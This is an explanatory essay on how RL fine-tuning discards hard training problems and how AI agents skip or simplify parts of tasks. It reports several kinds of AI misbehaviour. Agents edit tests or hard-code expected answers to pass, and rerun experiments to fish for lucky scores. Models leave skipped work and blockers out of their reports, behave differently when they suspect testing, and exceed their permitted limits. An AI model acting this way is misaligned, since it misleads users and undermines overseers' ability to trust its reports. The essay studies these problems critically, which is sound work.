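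A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes them less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

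If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes the top of the formula 0 for every attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, but the software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all 16 succeed.

The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

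| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

If training goes through the set of problems 20 times, the model makes 320 attempts at the problem in the last row but has only a 27% chance of solving it at least once.

### Dynamic sampling and difficulty filters

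*DAPO* deals with these wasted groups through dynamic sampling. The software tries more problems than it needs, discards those whose attempts were all correct or all wrong, and continues until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. Adding this to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 42% to 50%. The benefit may depend on the setting, since *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required more computation and held back accuracy later in training.

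Dynamic sampling by itself does little harm when it discards a hard problem, because a group of failed attempts would have taught the model nothing and the problem stays in the data for another try. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when every problem gets the same number of attempts, hard ones are "statistically destined" to be discarded repeatedly.

Filters that developers apply before training can remove a problem permanently. For *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral had a model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those it never solved or solved too often. Mistral then repeated the process with a stronger model, because the weaker one's results did not measure difficulty well enough. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains AI agents to analyse data, keeps problems with a success rate between 10% and 80%, or one to six successes in eight attempts.

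These filters drop many problems that the model can sometimes solve. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts in a filter like Mistral's, and a 66% chance of failing all eight in a filter like *VeriGraph*'s.

### Why developers filter

The main reason for filtering in advance is to save computation. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved fewer than half of the 17,000 problems in a popular training set, even with 32 attempts at each. At 16 attempts per problem, one pass through that set would use more than 136,000 attempts on problems that would rarely teach the model anything. Filtering in advance avoids these attempts, whereas dynamic sampling discards them only after the model has made them.

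Filters also remove faulty problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly every time is marked wrong every time. Worse, if one attempt happens to make the same mistake as the key, GRPO strongly reinforces it. Mistral therefore removed problems on which most attempts agreed with one another but not with the key. This probably also removed some sound problems, because language models often agree on a wrong answer, as Kim and colleagues found.

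In at least one data set, most of the problems that a model failed on every attempt were not faulty. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, started with 2,000 competition problems that had already passed quality checks. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed all 64 attempts at 147 of them, but a stronger model solved 136 of those. At most 11 were therefore faulty, unless some of the stronger model's answers matched answer keys that were wrong.

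It is less clear how difficult the remaining problems should be. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared training a model on open-ended questions that it passed 20% to 50% of the time with training it on harder ones that it passed 10% to 30% of the time. The harder set gave worse results on two of three tests, but it was less than half the size, so difficulty may not explain the difference.

### What happens to the hardest problems

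Zhu and Han followed the 147 unsolved problems through 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO training on the full set. The share that the model could solve at least once in eight attempts rose to about 24% within 400 steps and then stopped rising. A filter applied once at the start would therefore have excluded about 35 problems that the model later became able to solve. The other problems stayed in the training set, but the model learned little or nothing from them.

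Adding easy problems can make this worse. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems it had failed 128 times in a row, with and without easier problems added.

| Training problems | Attempts at the hard problems that succeed | Hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts | Attempts at AIME 2025 that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
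| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard with hints, about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Even before training, the model solved a few of these problems when it tried again. This is unsurprising because a model with a 0.6% chance of solving a problem will fail 128 times in a row nearly half the time. Training on the hard problems alone then helped a great deal, since training can reinforce a single lucky success.

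Adding easy problems to the training mixture raised the score on AIME, a standard benchmark, but lowered the success rate on the hard problems. Developers who looked only at AIME would have preferred the mixture that did worst on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues attribute the fall to interference, in which training concentrates on problems that already produce rewards. Part of the fall may have occurred because hard problems made up only a fifth of the largest mixture, but hints restored the success rate with all the easy problems still included.

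### Does training extend what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this kind of training mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

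Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2% before training. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its average success rate has risen from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost certainly have solved both before training, but now it can solve only the first.

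Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained models' results. Yue and colleagues read an untrained model's answers to 25 elementary maths problems it rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the trained model solved almost no AIME 2024 problems that the untrained one couldn't.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a model can gain new abilities even when its pass@256 falls. They tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. After training, the model solved some of these, but it failed every attempt at a larger number of problems it had previously solved. Chance accounts for some of the change in both directions, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in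 256 attempts.

Their more persuasive evidence comes from varying the training problems. When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's. GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, so they gave every wrong answer a fixed penalty, which pushes the model away from failed approaches. Training only on problems with higher success rates tended to lower pass@256.

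They then built a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the untrained model solved 16 at least once in 256 attempts, GRPO's model 14 and the new method's model 19. With a single attempt, GRPO's model did slightly better than the new method's, at 10.8% against 9.9%. A difference of a few problems on one small test is weak evidence, but on three larger tests the new method's model also solved at least as large a share of problems in 256 attempts as the untrained model.

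Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides find that standard training makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve, often at the expense of problems they solve only occasionally. Chen and colleagues give good reason to think that this trade-off results from how developers distribute the training and could be avoided. But most of this evidence comes from mathematics and from models far smaller than today's leading ones.

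### Recovering the hard problems

The simplest remedy is more attempts. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a second stage of training on problems that the model had failed eight times but solved at least once in 512 attempts. The model's score on AIME 2024 kept improving, while the score of a version that stayed on moderately difficult problems levelled off. The developers used only problems with verified answers, which dealt with faulty answer keys. *Reinforce-Ada* also gives harder problems more attempts. This can take a lot of computation, because a problem with a 0.1% success rate needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

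Hints can produce successes with far fewer attempts. Zhu and Han showed their small model the first part of the stronger model's solution to each of the 147 unsolved problems, then let it make eight attempts.

| Share of the solution shown | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

They then trained the model on 128 of these problems and gradually withdrew the hints. Once at least half of its attempts at a problem succeeded with a shorter hint, it no longer got longer ones for that problem. The trained model averaged 47.3% across nine tests without hints, compared with 44.3% after ordinary training on all 2,000 problems. Given 256 attempts at each of 90 competition problems, it solved 70% of them at least once (pass@256), compared with 60% after ordinary training and 57.8% before any training.

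Zhu and Han describe this as a sixteenfold gain in data efficiency, but they count only the training problems. Finding the unsolved ones took 128,000 attempts, and the hints came from a much stronger model, which ordinary training didn't use. Copying that model's solutions worked less well, averaging 39.8%.

Qu and colleagues used the opening of human solutions as hints. When the training mixture contained no easy problems, these hints raised the share of hard problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 32.9% to 42.5%. Training the model to copy full human solutions instead reduced the share to 12.4%, perhaps because people write solutions in a very different style from the model's own reasoning.

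Other forms of help also work. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems that a model had never solved and gave it a simpler related problem alongside each one. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in easier forms. At least one major developer, Baidu, has adopted hints. Its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving partial hints on hard problems and reducing them as the model improves.

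A model can also learn from its failed attempts. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model failed a problem it was about to solve, it was less certain of the next word near the start of its answer than when it failed a problem it would keep failing. It therefore still had several approaches open. The paper's method penalises failures with this early uncertainty more heavily, because the model can more easily switch to another approach. The method raised pass@256 by 10 percentage points on AIME 2024 (about three problems) and 6.6 on AIME 2025 (about two).

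### How far the parallel with human triage goes

As in human triage, a prediction of failure can be self-fulfilling. A filter removes a problem because the model has always failed it, and the model then gets no practice at it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a higher pass@1, a usual measure of performance, can hide the loss of problems the model used to solve occasionally. That loss matters to people who let a model make many attempts and use software to pick out a correct one. Developers can at least watch for wasted practice by recording, from the first step of training, the share of groups with identical results, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends.

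But nobody suffers when a model skips a training problem, whereas an untreated infant dies. Developers usually know the answer already, so solving the problem is useful only for what the model learns. This is why they also drop problems that the model always solves, while police or surgeons ranking cases by predicted success would put their surest cases first. Developers can also use the known answer to give the model hints, but a detective has no solution to consult.

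A skipped problem also doesn't get worse with time. Once the model has improved, it can try the problem again, and a checker can mark the new attempts with little effort, but developers have to arrange this. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA removes problems with no successes after each pass through the training data, but gives each one a 10% chance of returning, in case the model has since learned enough to solve it. This is close to a random check, and a failed attempt harms no patient, victim or applicant.

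## AI agents choosing what to work on

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and decides what to do next. It breaks a large task into subgoals, such as finding a file or fixing one error. Although developers choose the problems a model practises on during training, the agent decides which subgoals to put serious effort into while it works.

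Here, a case is one part of a task, and it is winnable if the agent would complete it with full effort. An agent can avoid difficult work by finishing the easier parts of a task and leaving the rest. It can also replace the task with an easier one, such as by changing a test so that faulty code passes. It may then leave this out of its final report. These behaviours often occur together but can have different causes. An agent that skips part of a task may prefer easy work or be unable to do the hard part. In either case, failing to mention the gap is a separate fault.

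### Eight subtasks out of ten

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to new software and divides the job into ten subtasks. Eight are easy, such as copying product descriptions, and would each take a skilled person an hour. The other two, moving the customer accounts and connecting the payment system, would take 16 hours each. The agent finishes the eight easy subtasks and leaves the two hard ones.

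| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among attempted subtasks | 8 ÷ 8 | 100% |
| Completion rate | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| Share of the work done | 8 ÷ 40 hours | 20% |
| Shops ready to open | 0 ÷ 1 | 0% |

The completion rate counts every subtask equally, so it doesn't show which ones are missing. If 100 companies gave the agent the same job of building a shop, it would average 80% completion, but none of the shops could take payments.

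Suppose the agent could have moved the accounts but not connected the payment system. Then nine subtasks were winnable and it missed one, a miss rate of 11%. By hours, it missed 16 of the 24 winnable hours, or 67%.

The agent can raise its completion rate to 90% through substitution, by building a payment page that shows customers a thank-you message without charging them and marking that subtask as done. An agent that draws up its own list of subtasks can also raise the rate without doing more work. If it splits the eight easy subtasks into 30 smaller ones, it completes 30 of 32, or 94%. Developers who reward agents for a high completion rate therefore risk goal displacement, as the states that published surgeons' death rates did.

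### Leaving the harder parts

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models got 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

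They also warn that the models may have met the easier 65% of the requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

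The models' poor judgement of their own output could explain why an agent reuses an old idea and stops after one attempt, even if it has no preference for easy work. An agent that overrates its first attempt has no reason to make a second.

Clearer evidence that ability matters comes from a programming contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, couldn't add any new ideas to the fastest existing solution, so they began from an earlier one and mostly adjusted its settings. The earlier solution made 10.5 passes through the training images, and both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75 in every run. Fable, a stronger model, did find new ideas. The older models' small adjustments were probably the best they could do.

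Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early users of GPT-6.2 complained that it declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI believes some of these users had missed last-minute improvements to the models. Complaints like these can't show whether the models could have finished the work.

None of these results shows that agents prefer easy work. To test for this, researchers could let an agent finish a task, then give it each skipped part on its own with the same tools and time. If it completes six of 20 skipped parts, inability can't explain why it skipped those six. This would work like Kent's random check on assaults but require far fewer resources, because an agent can start again from a saved copy of the project. The researchers would also need to rule out the simpler explanation that the agent ran out of time or forgot part of its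 instructions.

### Replacing the task with an easier one

Epoch's InnovationEval asks agents to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

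Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gains. Sol's method achieved 35% of them by a generous assessment, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training and excluded improvements outside the task. Fable's method produced no improvement.

Both models then repeated almost identical training runs, in effect switching from finding a better method to the easier task of getting a higher score by luck. If a method has no effect and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above.

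Both models recognised the problem in their reasoning. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. This is good evidence of substitution and poor reporting, but weaker evidence of a preference for easy work, because the models turned to reruns while struggling to make progress on the real task. Owen and Bye also say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

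Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still couldn't match its results. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, then presented a different change as its main new idea, although that change contributed little to its score. Stopping there resembles triage by predicted success, since the agent took a few early failures as a sign that the method wouldn't work, when the published results show that it could.

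Impossible tasks reveal substitution more directly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, so an honest agent would score zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version, which was based on problems from real software projects. Agents' methods included editing the tests and writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

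Nobody could have done the task properly, so the experiment shows what agents do when the honest result is a failure, not whether they choose easy work over hard work they could have done. In another version of the test, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could stop and refer the problem to a person. Much of the cheating therefore seems to depend on whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop.

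Newer models behave better in at least one test of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It measures whether a model goes beyond its permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, an agent can stay within its limits and still hand in easier work than its user asked for.

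### Leaving obstacles out of the report

An agent that can't finish part of a task can still tell its user. Suppose a manager asks for a company's annual sales, and the file for one month is missing. If the agent reports this, the manager can look for the file. If it instead presents the sum of the other 11 months as the annual total, the figure will be about 8% too low, and the manager will have no reason to check it.

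In two tests, OpenAI's newest models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

The finding is about what the models report. It doesn't show that they chose easier work or could have overcome the obstacles. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can mention obstacles with suitable instructions. A user could add a similar instruction, asking the agent to list everything it skipped, simplified or couldn't check. If the list is complete, the user could also work out what share of the whole task the agent's successes represent.

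Earlier models had improved on a similar test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when models were given a web browsing tool that didn't work, the older o3 misled the user in 61% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-5. So the problem can shrink with training and then grow again in a later model.

Tests may also understate how often agents leave things out in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety report, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. If a model reports more honestly when it suspects a test, it will leave things out more often in ordinary use than it did in testing. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

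Some misleading reports come from bad judgement. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra mentioned the blank answers but attributed them to the wrong cause, presenting them as a key finding about the models' abilities. An instruction to disclose obstacles would not have helped, because Astra had not identified its own setup as an obstacle.

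### Does AI steer research towards what is easy to check?

If agents choose what to study, or people choose projects that suit their agents, the same problem could affect whole fields of research. Models trained on problems with checkable answers will probably be most useful on such questions, so scientists who want results will have a reason to ask them more often.

Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

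The best measurement of a narrowing in research comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The study used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use shrank the range of topics that scientists collectively studied by 4.63% and reduced their engagement with one another's work by 22%. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws research towards areas that already have plenty of data.

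A 4.63% reduction is small, and it may not all be an effect of AI. Scientists can apply AI most easily in fields that already have good data, so those fields would contain more AI papers even if no one changed topic. Papers that use AI also share methods and vocabulary, which could make their subjects look more alike than they are. The study covers several decades and counts older forms of machine learning, so most of its papers predate agents and it can't show how much agents will narrow research. There is still reason to expect more narrowing, because a researcher who moves to a data-rich topic gets the extra papers and citations, while everyone shares the loss from the neglected topic.

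The argument is especially strong for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AI companies hope to automate much of this work. Some alignment questions have measurable answers, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Others don't, such as whether a model that behaves well under supervision would still do so if it could avoid it. An automated researcher could do very well on a count of solved problems by making hundreds of improvements on the measurable questions, while making no progress on the others.

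Models still lack the judgement to choose the right questions. Baig, Joren and Benton built TASTE, a test in which a model predicts which of several proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. On 92 pairs of proposals, leading models scored between about 41% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the best model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced people would score 77%.

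The test shows a lack of ability, not a preference for measurable work. It also uses experienced researchers' opinions as the correct answers, so a model that scored 100% would reproduce their taste, including any tendency to overlook certain questions. The "la Caixa" Foundation's models similarly learn from its reviewers' scores.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experiments, but argues that automated experiments could help people learn how to automate conceptual research safely. On this view, it makes sense to start with the measurable problems. This is reasonable as long as the early results make the later questions easier to check and someone then studies those questions.

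Another reply is that people already behave this way. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem*, argues that most human alignment researchers work on problems where they can make visible progress and avoid the hardest ones. If so, automated research should be compared with what people actually do. Automation might improve the balance, since people could leave measurable problems to agents and spend their time on the rest. But this would work only if the agents reported clearly which questions they had not answered, and InnovationEval found misleading reports even on a task with a numerical score.

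### Trying every problem on the list

Agents can also attempt cases that people have neglected. A mathematician may need weeks for a serious attempt at an open problem, so most obscure problems get none. If an agent's attempt takes only some computing time, a research team can try a whole list without first predicting which problems are promising.

A website by the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects many of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems that the site listed as open, as described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The system first checked its own answers, then mathematicians graded those that passed.

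| Result | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed the system's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians could clearly grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

The other eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in published work that the website had missed. Feng and colleagues suggest that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They were solvable, but few people had attempted them, as with many of the rape cases that American investigators later reopened.

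The sweep also produced clear examples of substitution. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a version of the problem that Erdős didn't intend. The website's wording sometimes allowed a trivial reading, and the system proved that instead of the interesting one. It didn't necessarily choose these readings because they were easier, since it may not have detected that the wording was faulty. But counting all 63 answers as successes would have made the results look almost five times as good.

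Checking the answers took much more effort than generating them. Mathematicians graded 200 answers to find 13 useful ones. If each took two hours to grade, that is about 31 hours per useful answer. Curl's volunteers faced a similar burden when few of the vulnerability reports they received were real. Proofs that software can check would remove much of this work, although someone would still have to confirm that the software checked the intended problem.

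The system ran in late 2025, and today's models would probably solve more of the list. The results still give a minimum of 1.9% for the share of the 700 problems that were winnable, since another attempt might have solved some of the 488 without a promising answer. In this respect, a sweep resembles the very lenient officer in the first section's example.

Historical ciphers gave a much higher yield. AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of these ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI users had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

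Tomokiyo's statement is more informative than the number of solved ciphers because it compares the successes with a list that existed before anyone started. More than half of the listed ciphers proved solvable, although specialists had left them unsolved. That share helps someone judge whether a neglected cipher is solvable. To decide whether to work on one for an evening, they would also need the number of failed attempts, which the statement doesn't include.

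Readers can't answer either question from a list of successes alone. Suppose a company announces that its agent has solved 12 old problems. The announcement would be the same whether the agent had tried 15 problems, a success rate of 80%, or 1,500, a success rate of 0.8%. Failures can go unreported even if nobody hides them. If 1,000 hobbyists each try one problem and 12 succeed, those 12 will probably post their results and most of the others will post nothing. People may also first try the problems they expect AI to solve, so the early success rate can be higher than the rate on the remaining problems.

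Solutions to maths problems and ciphers are unusually easy to check. Software can verify a formal proof, and the right key to a long cipher turns it into readable text. These sweeps show that AI can reach cases people have neglected, but they don't resolve the worry about questions with no clear test of success. For such questions, a team can still publish its list before it starts and report what happened to each one, including those the agent never attempted.
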